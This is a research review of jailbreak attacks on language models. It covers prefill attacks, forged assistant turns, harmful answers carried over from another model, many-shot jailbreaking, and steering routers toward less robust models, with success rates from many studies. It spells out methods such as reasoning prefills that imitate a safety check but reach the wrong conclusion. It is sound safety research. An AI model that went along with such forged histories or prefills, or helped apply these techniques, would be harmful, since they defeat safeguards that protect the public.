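Longer prefills weaken refusal more. In *J-Anchor*, Yang, Zhao and Li (2026) tracked signals of harmfulness and refusal inside newer small models over the course of the prefill. Both signals faded, but the refusal signal faded faster. By the end of the prefill, it had dropped to its usual level for harmless requests, while the harmfulness signal was still above its own usual level for such requests. Once the model began writing for itself, the refusal signal recovered more strongly in failed attacks than in successful ones.

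The table gives their attack success rates on 313 harmful requests. The short prefill was a fixed opening, and the long one forced the first 500 tokens of the reply.

| Model | No prefill | Short prefill | 500-token prefill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.9% | 65.2% | 90.4% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.0% | 82.7% | 92.3% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.0% | 77.3% | 91.7% |

Yang and colleagues also artificially strengthened the refusal signal while the models processed the prefill and wrote their replies. This cut the short prefill's success rate to 1.0% or less on all three models. For Llama and Qwen, the refusal signal itself seems to matter, because similar changes in random directions left success rates of 49.5% and 45.4%. For Gemma 4, random changes also cut the rate to 0.3%, so almost any disturbance may interrupt its harmful answers.

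### How often prefill attacks succeed

Simple prefills can work on nearly every request. In *Sockpuppetting*, Dotsinski and Eustratiadis (2026) tested three prefills on 100 harmful requests and used another language model to judge the replies. Without an attack, all three target models refused more than 93% of the time. The best single prefill succeeded on 98% of requests to Qwen3-8B, 77% to Llama 3.1 8B and about 22% to the older Gemma 7B. Trying all three prefills would have raised the success rate to 99% for Qwen and 90% for Llama, but left it at about 22% for Gemma.

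These figures come from a revised version of the paper. The first version, from January 2026, reported about 95% for Qwen and 77% for Llama. It also used "sockpuppetting" to mean ordinary prefill, as TrendAI still does. In the revised version, the word means an attack that searches for an effective string of tokens to put at the start of the reply.

Small changes to a prefill can greatly affect how often it works. The standard version worked on 61% of requests to Qwen, and a version that differed only in formatting worked on 98%. The same change made little difference on Llama. Testing with only one prefill may therefore make a model look much safer than it is. Refusal rates without an attack were no better a guide to how well a model resists prefill, since Qwen had the highest refusal rate but prefill also worked on it most often.

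The largest study of open-weight models, *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine, 2026), found the same weakness in every family it tested. It covered 50 models from six providers and used 179 clearly harmful requests. For each request, the researchers wrote five versions of each of 23 kinds of prefill. An answer counted as a success only if two judge models agreed that it gave substantial help. For comparison, the researchers also sent each request 115 times without prefill, to match the number of prefilled attempts.

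For most of the large recent models, the best single kind of prefill worked on 74% to more than 90% of requests. An attacker who could try all 23 kinds would have succeeded on nearly 100%. Larger models were generally no more resistant than smaller ones in the same family. Some of the success came from repetition alone, since DeepSeek-R1 gave at least one harmful answer to 83% of the requests when the researchers asked each one 115 times without a prefill.

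On average, prefills that made a general offer of help succeeded on 19.6% of requests, while those that named the task succeeded on 47.1%. More elaborate prefills, such as ones that imitated system messages, succeeded on up to 73.7%. The improvement from naming the task fits the probability account, because a reply that opens on the forbidden subject has fewer natural ways to continue harmlessly.

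TrendAI reports far lower rates, from 0.5% to 15.7%, on the seven models that accepted its prefills. Gemini 2.5 Flash was the most vulnerable at 15.7%, followed by Claude 4 Sonnet at 8.3%. GPT-4o had a rate of 1.4% and GPT-4o mini 0.5%. Three other models scored 0% because the interface rejected the request before it reached them, so those scores don't measure the models' own resistance. The article says it covers 11 models, but its results table lists only ten.

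Much of the difference comes from how successes are counted. Struppek and colleagues count a request as a success if any of up to 115 attempts works, while TrendAI divides the number of successes by all 420 attempts on a model (30 prompts with 14 prefills each). Gemini's 66 successes could have come from as few as five of the 30 prompts or from all of them, so the share of prompts that worked at least once could be anywhere from 17% to 100%.

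The two tests also used different requests. TrendAI tried to get models to write malicious code or reveal their system instructions, and one of its published successes is a one-line script that makes a web page show a pop-up message. The company sells a scanner that includes this attack, so it has a commercial reason to stress the danger. Its results still suggest that some commercial models were vulnerable when a developer could reach them through an interface that accepted prefill.

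### Which models resisted

Some models can stop partway through a harmful answer. Gemma 7B often wrote something close to the accepting phrase and then refused, sometimes in the next sentence. Dotsinski and Eustratiadis saw this in all three models they tested, most often in Gemma and least often in Qwen, which matches the order of the success rates.

An earlier version of the paper describes a brief, informal trial in which Claude Haiku 4.5 did much the same. When the researchers started its answer with an accepting phrase about hacking, the model listed some general steps, then said it would stop and not provide actual hacking strategies. When they used a longer prefill on a more dangerous subject, a separate safety system blocked the reply almost immediately. They couldn't tell whether the model had begun to comply or the prefill itself had triggered the block.

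A model may also recognise that it didn't write the words in its own reply. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that Claude Opus 4.5, when asked, identified 9% to 35% of prefills that went against its preferences, without wrongly flagging any genuine text. Models also often went back to their usual answer without mentioning a problem. Style mismatches mainly affected whether they flagged the text as foreign, while preference mismatches mainly affected whether they reverted.

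### Whether reasoning first helps

Reasoning models write out their reasoning before the final answer, which could give them another chance to refuse. The clearest evidence comes from OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. When Struppek and colleagues put the prefill at the start of its reasoning, at least one attempt succeeded on only 25% of requests. The model usually explained briefly why the request was not allowed, then refused.

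The protection disappeared when the attacker left the reasoning stage empty and put the prefill in the final answer. At least one attempt then succeeded on 99% or more of requests. Without its reasoning, though, the model was much worse at difficult work. With almost all the prefills, its score on a mathematics test fell 10 to 54 percentage points below its normal 96.2%. The drop would matter to an attacker who needs complicated problem-solving, though perhaps not to one who wants facts.

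Reasoning also failed to prevent jailbreaks when the attacker tailored the prefill to the model. The researchers wrote an opening for gpt-oss-120b's reasoning that imitated the model's safety check but ended with the wrong conclusion. This prefill succeeded on 92.2% of requests, and the model's mathematics score fell by only 4.8 points.

The thinking version of Qwen3-Next resisted prefilling more than most models did. The best general prefill worked on about 32% of requests, but trying all 23 kinds raised this to 75%. A tailored prefill worked on 54.8%, and on 83.8% when the attacker also cut the reasoning short. Unlike some older models, Qwen3-Next usually still reasoned when the attacker tried to make it skip reasoning altogether.

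Other reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2 Thinking, often wrote the harmful material in their reasoning and then refused in the final answer. Struppek and colleagues counted these as successful attacks because the material was usually well organised, often as step-by-step instructions or executable code. In a chat app that hides the reasoning, the user would see only the refusal.

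So reasoning helps mainly when nobody tampers with it. Users of a chat app can't write the model's reasoning or leave it blank, and a stronger model that takes over a conversation can reason from scratch. The low rate for gpt-oss-120b with general prefills may therefore be more relevant to a switching attack than its 99% rate, unless the user can choose a mode with little or no reasoning.

### Why these rates don't apply to switching

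In a switching attack, the older model's harmful answer is a finished assistant turn, and the stronger model starts a new reply. If *a* is the older model's answer and *u* is the user's next message, the probability of the stronger model's first token is *P*(*y*₁ | *x*, *a*, *u*). The transcript may influence that token but doesn't fix it in advance, so the model can still begin with a refusal, which its training makes the most likely opening.

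In the invented example, a prefill skips the step at which the model starts with a refusing phrase 98% of the time. A switching attack doesn't skip that step and can only change the 98%. Suppose an earlier harmful answer reduces it to 60%, and the model still goes on to refuse 10% of the time after an accepting phrase. The probability of a harmful answer is then 0.40 × 0.90, or 36%, compared with 90% for prefill and 1.8% for a direct request. If the earlier answer changed neither probability, the attacker would gain nothing.

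A new turn may help the model refuse. Each of the model's turns in the transcript opens with a short marker called the assistant header. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that when this header is inserted in the middle of an answer, the model's internal recognition of harm is much easier to detect there than at ordinary words. The signal also became clearer as the harmful answer grew longer. In a switching attack, the service adds a new header after the whole harmful answer, where this recognition should be strong. But Kwon's results show that recognition doesn't guarantee refusal.

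But in a switching attack, the user's last message can look harmless, which gives the model less to refuse. In the prefill experiments, the last message was generally the harmful request, so the success rates for prefill are not an upper limit for switching.

A few results involve finished turns, but they are inconclusive. Most of TrendAI's successful attempts included an invented earlier message in which the assistant agreed to answer everything. Those attempts also gave the model a persona and ended with a prefill, so they don't show the effect of that message alone. AISI found that models sometimes disowned earlier assistant turns they hadn't written, but how often depended heavily on the task and on small formatting details.

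Blocking prefill doesn't prevent a switching attack either, because a switching attack needs only complete replies, which the older model writes. When Dotsinski and Eustratiadis wrote the first version of their paper, OpenAI's interface accepted complete past replies but not partial ones. This ruled out their prefill attack, but they noted that a caller could still invent earlier replies to steer the conversation.

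## How harmful answers earlier in a conversation affect the next one

After a switch, the stronger model reads the other model's answer before writing its own reply. That answer could weaken its refusal in several ways. The model may imitate the transcript's pattern of answering harmful requests with harmful answers. It may keep its reply consistent with what looks like its own earlier behavior. Or it may treat the request as already approved because earlier replies complied.

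These explanations predict different things. If models imitate earlier answers, more examples should strengthen the effect, and it should matter little who seems to have written them. If models stay consistent with their own earlier answers, a harmful answer should have more effect in an assistant turn than in a user's message, and less effect on a model that detects that it did not write the turn. If models respond to apparent approval, a history that looks respectable should help the attacker even if it contains nothing harmful.

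### Invented histories

The simplest experiment is to make up the earlier answer, which Russinovich and Salem (2025) called the Context Compliance Attack in *Jailbreaking is (Mostly) Simpler Than You Think*. The caller sends a short conversation on a sensitive subject, including an invented assistant turn. In that turn, the assistant briefly discusses the subject, offers to say more and asks whether the user would like the forbidden material. The caller's last message accepts the offer.

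The two Microsoft researchers tried this on 11 tasks with models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other developers. They made up to five attempts at each task, checked the replies by hand and counted a task as a success if any attempt worked. Nearly every model complied with most tasks, usually on the first attempt. The Llama 3.1 models completed all 11, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed all but one. OpenAI's o1 refused more often, for example on the drug and poison recipes. Only the two Llama 2 models, the oldest in the test, refused every task.

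The experiment doesn't show how much the invented turn contributed, because Russinovich and Salem report no results for the same tasks without it. Some of the tasks were also mild enough that many models would probably do them if a user just asked, such as writing a profanity-filled rant about inflation or a story about a fight.

Microsoft's *Jailbreaking is (mostly) simpler than you think* (2025), a blog post about the attack, traces the weakness to services that accept whatever conversation history the caller sends. According to the post, Copilot and ChatGPT are not susceptible, because they keep the conversation on their own servers and their users can't write an assistant turn.

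A switching attack gets around this because the older model writes the harmful turn, so the attacker doesn't need to forge it. Microsoft also suggests that providers sign histories cryptographically, which would reveal any changes by the caller. But the older model's answer would have a valid signature, since the service produced it.

Microsoft's invented turns contained little harmful material and mostly offered to provide it. An older model might write something similar without a full jailbreak, which would make the first step of a switching attack easier. Nobody appears to have tested this.

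### One harmful answer from another model

The published experiment closest to switching models is *Response Attack* (Miao, Li and colleagues, 2025), which uses a real harmful answer from a different model. The researchers had an open model, modified not to refuse, rewrite each harmful request in a milder form, for instance as academic research, and then answer it. They put the request and answer into the target model's history and added a last message asking for something further, such as an alternative method.

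Researchers tested eight target models, including GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and counted a reply as a success only if a judge model gave it the highest harm score. With one attempt per request, the attack succeeded 78.7% of the time on average, compared with 48.5% when the targets received only the rewritten request. The success rate rose for all eight models, by between 14 and 46 percentage points. The comparison removed both the harmful answer and the last message, so the increase reflects their combined effect.

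In another version, the earlier answer was only an outline, and the last message asked the target to fill in the details. This succeeded 73.3% of the time. This version is closer to what an attacker wants from switching models, because the target has to supply the details that the other model left out.

When Miao and colleagues replaced the harmful answer with a sentence agreeing to provide it, the attack succeeded much less often, at a rate of 40.5%, which is below the rate for the rewritten request alone. This is hard to explain if models comply mainly because they seem to have already agreed to. The target models also didn't simply copy the earlier answer. GPT-4o's replies scored 0.11 on BLEU-4, a standard measure of shared word sequences that runs from 0 to 1, though they could still have repeated many of the same ideas in other words.

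The request that produced the harmful answer also affects the next one, because it stays in the transcript. When the history contained the original, blunt request and the answer to it, the average success rate fell to 57.2%. For GPT-4.1 it fell from 78.5% to 20.0%, well below the 51.0% for the rewritten request with no history. Deleting the blunt request but keeping the answer raised GPT-4.1's rate to 50.5%, so the request itself seems to have made the model more likely to refuse.

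An attacker who switches models can't easily delete the request, since editing an earlier message in a chat app usually makes the app generate a new answer. A crude jailbreak that works on the older model may therefore make the stronger one more likely to refuse. But if the older model answers a mild-sounding request, the results suggest that *c*, the chance that the stronger model continues, could be quite high. Its value for current models is uncertain because the targets in this experiment date from 2024 and 2025.

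*ContextualJailbreak*, a newer paper, used an automated search to develop whole invented conversations against gpt-oss-120b, then sent the 40 most successful ones unchanged to five commercial models. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash gave a seriously harmful answer 70% of the time, compared with 17.5% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 15% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Both Claude models refused outright in more than 60% of cases. Susceptibility to an invented history thus varies greatly between developers, at least when the attacker hasn't adapted the history to the target.

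### The same request with and without a history

Researchers can isolate the effect of conversation history by sending the same final message twice, once after the earlier turns and once by itself. Kumarappan and Mujoo (2025) did this in *Automating Deception* with seven models and 1,500 scripted conversations, 1,000 about illegal activities and 500 about offensive content.

Each script had five user messages. In the illegal-activity scripts, the user asked what a crime was, what the penalties were and how the authorities had dealt with past cases. The user then claimed to have a relevant job and asked how such crimes work. The final message asked how someone could commit one without being caught. The target model wrote all the replies itself. The table gives the attack success rates for the final message.

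| Model | Illegal activities, no history | Illegal activities, with history | Offensive content, no history | Offensive content, with history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.7% | 33.5% | 88.0% | 97.4% |
| GPT-4o | 27.4% | 59.4% | 73.8% | 66.0% |
| GPT-5 | 28.9% | 43.9% | 78.8% | 84.6% |
| GPT-5 mini | 11.6% | 24.1% | 78.8% | 68.2% |
| GPT-5 nano | 11.8% | 14.4% | 71.2% | 80.8% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.1% | 1.7% | 0.6% | 1.0% |
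| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.3% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

For requests about illegal activities, all five GPT models became more vulnerable when the conversation already contained harmful answers, though the increase for GPT-5 nano is small enough that it could be due to chance. GPT-4o mini went from almost never complying to complying a third of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash complied slightly less often with such a history.

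Imitation can't easily explain the GPT results, because most of the earlier replies were definitions, penalties and court cases. In the fourth message, however, the user asked how the crimes work, and some models may have given a partly harmful answer. The results fit apparent approval better, because by the last message the conversation looks like research that the model has already helped with several times. The user repeated their claimed job in the final message in both conditions, so that claim alone doesn't account for the difference.

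Conversation history can also make a model refuse more often. GPT-4o and GPT-5 mini complied with fewer of the offensive requests when the earlier turns were included. While designing the scripts, Kumarappan and Mujoo also noticed that more mentions of the sensitive subject led to more refusals. The offensive-content rates should be read with some caution because the judge model was instructed to count any reply written as a first-person article as a success, even if it included a disclaimer.

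Google's filters may account for part of Gemini's resistance. Google's interface sometimes blocked a request before the model wrote anything, and Kumarappan and Mujoo counted these blocks as refusals. The resistance also didn't extend to conversations that already contained a harmful answer. When Miao and colleagues tested an April 2025 preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash, their attack succeeded on 83.5% of requests, more than on any other model in that comparison. The two studies used different model versions, requests and scoring, so their results don't contradict each other, but a model that resists a gradual build-up may still continue a harmful answer it didn't write.

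### How the effect grows with more examples

The best evidence for imitation comes from many-shot jailbreaking, in which the attacker fills the transcript with invented exchanges where the assistant answers harmful questions, then adds the question they want answered. *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus et al., 2024) found that five such examples had no effect on Claude 2.0, whereas 256 worked consistently. On requests about topics such as weapons and disinformation, the success rate was still rising when the prompt reached about 70,000 tokens.

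The effect grew in a regular way. If *n* is the number of examples, the average negative log-probability of a harmful reply followed

−*E*[log *P*(harmful reply | *n* examples)] = *C* × *n*^(−*α*) + *K*.

Here *C* sets the starting level, *α* determines how quickly the model picks up the pattern, and *K* is the value the curve approaches as *n* grows. A lower total means a harmful reply is more likely. With the invented values *C* = 10, *α* = 0.5 and *K* = 0, the total is 10 after one example, 2.5 after 16 and 0.625 after 256. For a single request, the probability of a harmful reply is then about 0.005%, 8% and 54%, respectively. An attack can therefore look ineffective with a few examples and still work with a few hundred.

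Anil and colleagues found the same kind of curve when models learned harmless tasks from examples, which suggests that many-shot jailbreaking uses a model's ordinary ability to pick up patterns. Larger models in the Claude 2.0 family learned faster from the examples, so they needed fewer. The examples also had to be varied. Examples about discrimination alone didn't get the model to help with deception, but a mixture of other subjects did.

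Later work has partly confirmed this account. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) reproduced the relation on Llama 3.1 8B. But the method worked poorly as an attack in Miao and colleagues' comparison, succeeding on 6.7% of requests on average and on none for GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

In *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested Llama and Qwen models with prompts of up to 128,000 tokens and found that the length of the prompt mattered more than the number of examples in it. Harmless questions and answers worked about as well as harmful ones, and often better on Llama models. Even meaningless filler text could weaken refusal. As prompts got longer, the attack success rate typically peaked at around 500 to 1,000 tokens, fell, and rose again near the maximum length.

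These results suggest that very long prompts weaken refusal whatever they contain. However, most of the experiments also included an instruction to play a secret role. With a neutral instruction, the models mostly resisted until the prompt was close to its maximum length. Kim and colleagues also measured how often attacks succeeded rather than the probability of a harmful reply, which can change long before any attack succeeds.

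Miao and colleagues' attack succeeded on most requests after a single harmful answer, even though five examples had no effect in many-shot jailbreaking, according to Anil and colleagues. Long prompts and imitation of many examples therefore can't explain the attack's success. The most likely reason is that the last message can look harmless after a switch between models, whereas in many-shot jailbreaking it is a new harmful question that the model has to recognise and refuse.

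An attacker who switches models could in principle combine the two methods by first collecting many harmful answers from the older model. Anil and colleagues noted that ChatGPT and Claude.ai didn't let users insert the invented exchanges that the basic method needs. A less robust model in the selector could supply real ones. However, collecting hundreds of them would take hundreds of messages, which would give the service many chances to notice.

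### An assistant turn or pasted text

If models' answers mainly stay consistent with their earlier ones, the same harmful answer should be much more likely to lead to another when it appears as an assistant turn than when the user pastes it in as text. Two experiments tested this and got different results.

Miao and colleagues put the rewritten request, the harmful answer and the follow-up into a single user message. *ContextualJailbreak* did the same with its longer invented conversations and tested them on four open models. The table compares average success rates. For the longer conversations, it shows both the share of replies that scored at least 4 out of 5 for harm and the share that scored 5.

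| Attack | Request alone | Everything in one user message | Separate turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| One harmful answer, top score | 48.5% | 74.8% | 78.7% |
| Longer conversation, score of 4 or 5 | 37.5% | 73.5% | 97.5% |
| Longer conversation, score of 5 | 9.0% | 29.0% | 90.0% |

With a single harmful answer, the assistant label changed the success rate by only about four percentage points. Marking the pasted parts as "User" and "Assistant" hardly mattered, since the rate was 74.6% with the markings and 74.8% without them. The effect of pasting varied by model. It lowered the rate from 69.0% to 56.0% for the smaller Llama 3 model and from 79.0% to 69.0% for GPT-4o, but raised it slightly for GPT-4.1 and QwQ-32B.

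The longer conversations were far more effective as separate turns than when pasted into one message, especially for the most harmful answers. *ContextualJailbreak* attributes this to consistency, since the model seems to have already accepted the scenario and would have to contradict itself to refuse. But the paper's automated search had developed the conversations as separate turns and kept the versions that worked best in that form, so any other format was likely to do worse. The conversations also typically began with a system message, which usually carries more authority than a user's, and pasting everything into one message removed that advantage.

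The comparison with a single answer is fairer because Miao and colleagues didn't optimise the text for either format, and it is closer to what happens when a user switches models. It suggests that the content of the earlier answer matters much more than its label, and that opening a new chat after a switch would offer little protection if the attacker could paste in the old answer.

Models may give little weight to role labels because they infer who is speaking largely from style. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) trained probes to detect how a model represents the role of each piece of text. The training examples were identical web text under different role labels, so the probes could learn only the effect of the labels. They then applied the probes to a conversation about gardening that included a model's written reasoning. The probes gave an average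 probability of 85% that the reasoning was the model's own, both with the correct labels and with everything labelled as the user's text.

Ye and colleagues added invented reasoning to harmful requests, all inside the user's message, and the target models often acted on the reasoning as if it were their own. The attack succeeded 61% of the time when the reasoning imitated the target's style, but only 10% when another model had rephrased the same argument. An answer that the user pastes in could likewise pass for the model's own if it sounds like the model, though models may treat a finished answer differently from reasoning.

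### Whether models recognise a foreign turn

Large models do process their own text differently from other models' text. Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, measured the entropy of a model's predictions,

*H* = −Σ *P*(*v*) log *P*(*v*),

where the sum runs over every possible next token *v*. Entropy is low when the model is confident about what comes next. The researchers gave five large chat models each other's answers to the same 20 questions, and every model was most confident when reading its own. For the Llama model they examined most closely, the gap was widest when the text was in an assistant turn. The effect was almost absent in models with about two billion parameters and grew with size.

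A stronger model could therefore detect that the older model's answer isn't its own, but it won't necessarily act on the difference. Asvin G. and Lindsey didn't test refusal.

*Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026), the study behind AISI's prefill results, also tested completed assistant turns. The researchers asked models to choose between two harmless options, such as indie games and blockbusters, then inserted an assistant turn favouring the option the model normally rejected and a user message asking for a final answer. Claude Opus 4.5 stuck with the inserted choice about two-thirds of the time. When asked afterwards whether any of its earlier text had been inserted, it said yes in only about 9% of cases.

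A single turn written by another model can thus change a model's answer even when the model has a stable preference. Refusal is probably harder to shift than a preference about games.

When another model rephrased the inserted text, the three Claude models' odds of identifying it as foreign rose by a factor of about 5 to 23, but the models were hardly any more likely to return to their own choice. If models followed the inserted turn because they treated it as their own, a foreign style should have made them follow it less. This is evidence against consistency as the main explanation, at least for harmless choices.

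Models also rarely mention that they didn't write an earlier assistant turn unless someone asks. Wang and colleagues replaced single assistant turns in ordinary conversations and tested 14 models. When asked about the replaced turns, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.80, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When the user only asked the models to continue, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 were the only ones that ever pointed out the replacement.

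In one of those cases, an earlier assistant turn contained a boast about committing fraud, and the user asked for more help. Opus 4.5 replied that it would never say such things and refused to continue. The researchers chose this example because it was striking, so it shows only that a model can respond this way. In a separate test with seriously harmful earlier actions, Opus 4.5 disowned 88% of the histories when asked. But Wang and colleagues had no genuine histories of that kind to compare, so the model may simply have been rejecting the behaviour.

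After a switch between two models from the same company, the stronger model may have more trouble recognizing that it didn't write the earlier answers, because the two may write alike. Asvin G. and Lindsey compared models from different developers, and Wang and colleagues left out turns by other Claude models in some of their tests of Claude models on longer transcripts. A switch in the Claude app would leave those turns in the conversation.

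## Routers that users can steer

In the attacks described so far, the user decides when to switch models. A router makes that decision instead, usually based on the user's message. A user who can't select the less robust model from a menu may therefore still be able to reach it by rewording the message.

### How a router chooses a model

A router is in effect a function that takes a message and some information about the account, and returns the model that should answer. With two models, the rule is

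*R*(*m*, *z*) = the more capable model if *S*(*m*, *z*) ≥ *τ*, and otherwise the less capable one.

Here *m* is the message, *z* is account information such as the subscription plan and remaining allowance, and *S* is a score for how much the message needs the more capable model. The operator chooses the threshold *τ*. Raising it saves money because more messages go to the cheaper model.

The score often comes from a small classifier that learned from past comparisons. For example, the open-source RouteLLM routers learned from 80,000 votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers, and from 120,000 artificial examples. Their score is the estimated probability that the more capable model would give the better answer. *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?* (Kassem, Schölkopf and Jin, 2025) defines the aim of routing as maximising *λQ* − *C*, a formula with no term for safety.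 *Q* is the quality of the answers, *C* is their cost and *λ* is the weight the operator gives to quality.

The user writes all of *m*, so an attacker can add some text *t* and change the decision from *R*(*m*, *z*) to *R*(*t* + *m*, *z*). If a forbidden request scores 0.6 and the threshold is 0.5, the added text only has to lower the score by a little more than 0.1. It doesn't have to change how the answering model responds. The account information is harder to change, but users can influence that too, for example by using up their allowance.

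Many routers also receive less of the conversation than the model that answers. *MultiTurnRoute* (2026) surveys routers that evaluate each message separately, some of which also factor in server load or the user's preference for speed. Such a router can't detect a harmful answer earlier in the conversation, even though the model it selects receives the whole transcript.

### The GPT-5 router

OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 with a router meant to spare users from choosing a model, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* (2025). The router chose between a fast model, gpt-5-main, and a reasoning model, gpt-5-thinking. According to the *GPT-5 System Card*, it considered the type of conversation, its complexity, the need for tools and the user's "explicit intent", such as a request to think hard. Users could therefore steer the router towards more reasoning by design, and it would be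 unsurprising if they could also steer it towards less.

OpenAI kept training the router on how people used it. OpenAI names three signals: when users switched models, which responses they preferred, and whether answers were correct. None of these directly measures safety. When users reached their usage limit, a mini version of each model handled the remaining messages, regardless of their content.

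OpenAI gave all the GPT-5 models, including the fast one, its newest form of safety training. As a precaution, it also activated extra safeguards for gpt-5-thinking in biology and chemistry, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm.

Smaller GPT-5 models were not necessarily easier to jailbreak either. In Kumarappan and Mujoo's tests without a conversation history, GPT-5 complied with requests about illegal activities more than twice as often as GPT-5 mini or GPT-5 nano. But OpenAI's developer interface offered all three as sizes of the thinking model, so the results don't show how gpt-5-main compared with gpt-5-thinking, which is the comparison that matters most for the router.

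The router also worked unreliably at first, and OpenAI said it had fixed the faulty routing after users complained (Fortune, 2025). Jiaxuan You, a computer scientist who studies routing, told Fortune that the router might sometimes send parts of one query to different models, but couldn't confirm this. People outside OpenAI therefore couldn't easily tell which model had written a particular answer.

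### The PROMISQROUTE claim

On 19 August 2025, the security company Adversa AI claimed that users could make old jailbreaks work again by getting the router to choose a less robust model. The company's *PROMISQROUTE* describes three attempts with a complicated jailbreak. ChatGPT refused it on the default setting. When the testers added wording that suggested a quick, light exchange, ChatGPT complied almost at once. When they manually selected the Thinking model, it refused after nearly a minute.

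We would expect this if the added wording had moved the request to the fast model. But Adversa never saw which model answered, and inferred it from speed and behaviour. In an earlier trial, the testers asked for GPT-4o by name and got a harmful answer, but acknowledged they couldn't be sure GPT-4o had written it.

There are at least two other explanations. The wording may have made the same model more likely to comply, perhaps by making it reason less. The result may also have been luck. If the jailbreak worked on a third of attempts regardless of the wording or model, the sequence of refusal, success and refusal would occur about 15% of the time (2/3 × 1/3 × 2/3). Adversa tried several jailbreaks, and its usual one had already worked on the default setting without any steering.

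A better test would be to send the jailbreak many times with and without the extra wording, first with the model fixed and then with the router on. If the wording helped only when the router was on, steering would be the likely explanation.

Adversa sells security services, so it has a commercial reason to present the weakness as serious. Its estimate that routing saves OpenAI $1.86 billion a year is based on guesses about traffic and prices, which Adversa warns readers not to take as fact. SecurityWeek's *GPT-5 Has a Vulnerability* repeated the estimate and listed GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o among the models that might answer, but OpenAI's description of the router includes neither. The article does not include a comment from OpenAI.

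### Harmful requests often go to the weaker model anyway

An attacker may not need to steer a router, because it may already send harmful requests to the weaker model. Kassem and colleagues tested routers with 50 harmful requests, both unchanged and with two kinds of jailbreak. The routers could choose between GPT-4o and Mistral-7B, a small model that is easy to jailbreak. Three open-source routers sent only 4%, 8% and 48% of the prompts to GPT-4o.

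The choice of model mattered a great deal. Mistral-7B complied every time, while GPT-4o refused all the unchanged requests and all those that used one of the two jailbreaks. The other jailbreak, which used persuasion, worked on GPT-4o 60% of the time.

The routers seemed to route messages largely by subject. They sent nearly all programming and mathematics questions to GPT-4o, even trivial ones, and more of the writing tasks to the smaller model. A router may handle a harmful request in plain prose as an easy writing task. Amazon's commercial router for Meta's models sent 69.3% of the harmful prompts to the larger model, while its commercial router for Anthropic's models sent 10%.

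### Experiments on steering

Shafran, Schuster and colleagues (2025) showed in *Rerouting LLM Routers* that a short string of text can control many routers. They started with ten identical tokens, repeatedly tried replacing one of them, and kept whichever version the router scored highest. The result was usually gibberish, but the same string worked in front of almost any question. Finding one took about 6 to 31 minutes on a single graphics processor.

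The researchers mainly steered questions towards the more expensive model, which someone might do to get better answers than they paid for. On four RouteLLM routers, the strings redirected 73% to 100% of the questions that would otherwise have gone to the cheaper model. Steering towards the cheaper model was less reliable, redirecting 67% to 78% of questions on the most vulnerable router but at most 5% on another.

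Strings developed on these routers also worked on some commercial routers that the researchers couldn't inspect. On Unify, they moved 79% to 91% of the cheaper model's questions to the expensive one. On NotDiamond, with GPT-4o as the expensive model, they moved 15% to 21%. On OpenRouter, 9 of 40 strings sent every question to GPT-4o, which made the answers more than eight times as expensive. Shafran and colleagues measured only cost and quality and left the effect on safety to later work.

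Telling the router to treat a question as complex usually failed. The researchers tried four such instructions. On one router, none of them moved any question to the stronger model, and all four sent every mathematics question to the weaker one. On another router, one of the same instructions moved nearly every question to the stronger model. These routers respond to the words of an instruction but not to its meaning, so they are a poor guide to GPT-5's router, which OpenAI designed to take account of what users ask for.

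In *RerouteGuard*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured safety directly, using the four RouteLLM routers to choose between GPT-4o and Mixtral, an older open model. They repeat Adversa's claim about GPT-5 but didn't test it. They sent each of 50 harmful requests once unchanged and once with each of four jailbreaks, for a total of 250 prompts. Without a router, GPT-4o gave harmful answers to 10.4% of the prompts and Mixtral to 76%.

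The table shows the share of prompts that got a harmful answer, with the share that went to Mixtral in brackets. The optimised text came from a search that used the router's scores. A language model wrote the readable text by summarising what certain example questions had in common.

| Router | No steering | Optimised text | Readable text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small classifier (BERT) | 45.2% (50.0%) | 52.4% (61.4%) | 47.3% (54.0%) |
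| Matrix factorisation | 42.8% (50.0%) | 73.4% (96.2%) | 63.7% (81.3%) |
| Similarity to past questions | 45.2% (50.4%) | 58.9% (72.6%) | 46.7% (53.3%) |
| Language model (Llama 3 8B) | 40.4% (50.0%) | 39.5% (47.8%) | 50.8% (67.0%) |

Steering worked very well on one router and much less well on the others. On the Llama router, the optimised text slightly reduced the number of harmful answers. The readable text was meant to represent an attacker who knows nothing about the router, but Zhang and colleagues chose the example questions using the same four routers, so a real outsider might do worse.

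The changes in harmful answers are almost exactly what the changes in routing would predict. If a share *w* of prompts goes to Mixtral, the expected rate of harmful answers is

*H* = *w* × 76% + (1 − *w*) × 10.4%.

For the matrix factorisation router, the formula gives 43.2% without steering and 73.5% with the optimised text, close to the measured rates of 42.8% and 73.4%. The added text therefore seems to have worked by changing which model answered, not by making either model more compliant. Under the formula, steering alone can't raise the rate above Mixtral's 76%, and it wouldn't change the rate if the two models were equally robust.

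Zhang and colleagues set the thresholds so that about half of the harmful prompts went to each model before steering. A real operator would probably set them using ordinary questions. On the matrix factorisation router, the median score was 0.10 for harmful prompts but between 0.16 and 0.26 for three sets of ordinary questions. A threshold based on ordinary questions would have sent most of the harmful prompts to Mixtral without steering, as Kassem and colleagues found, leaving fewer for steering to redirect.

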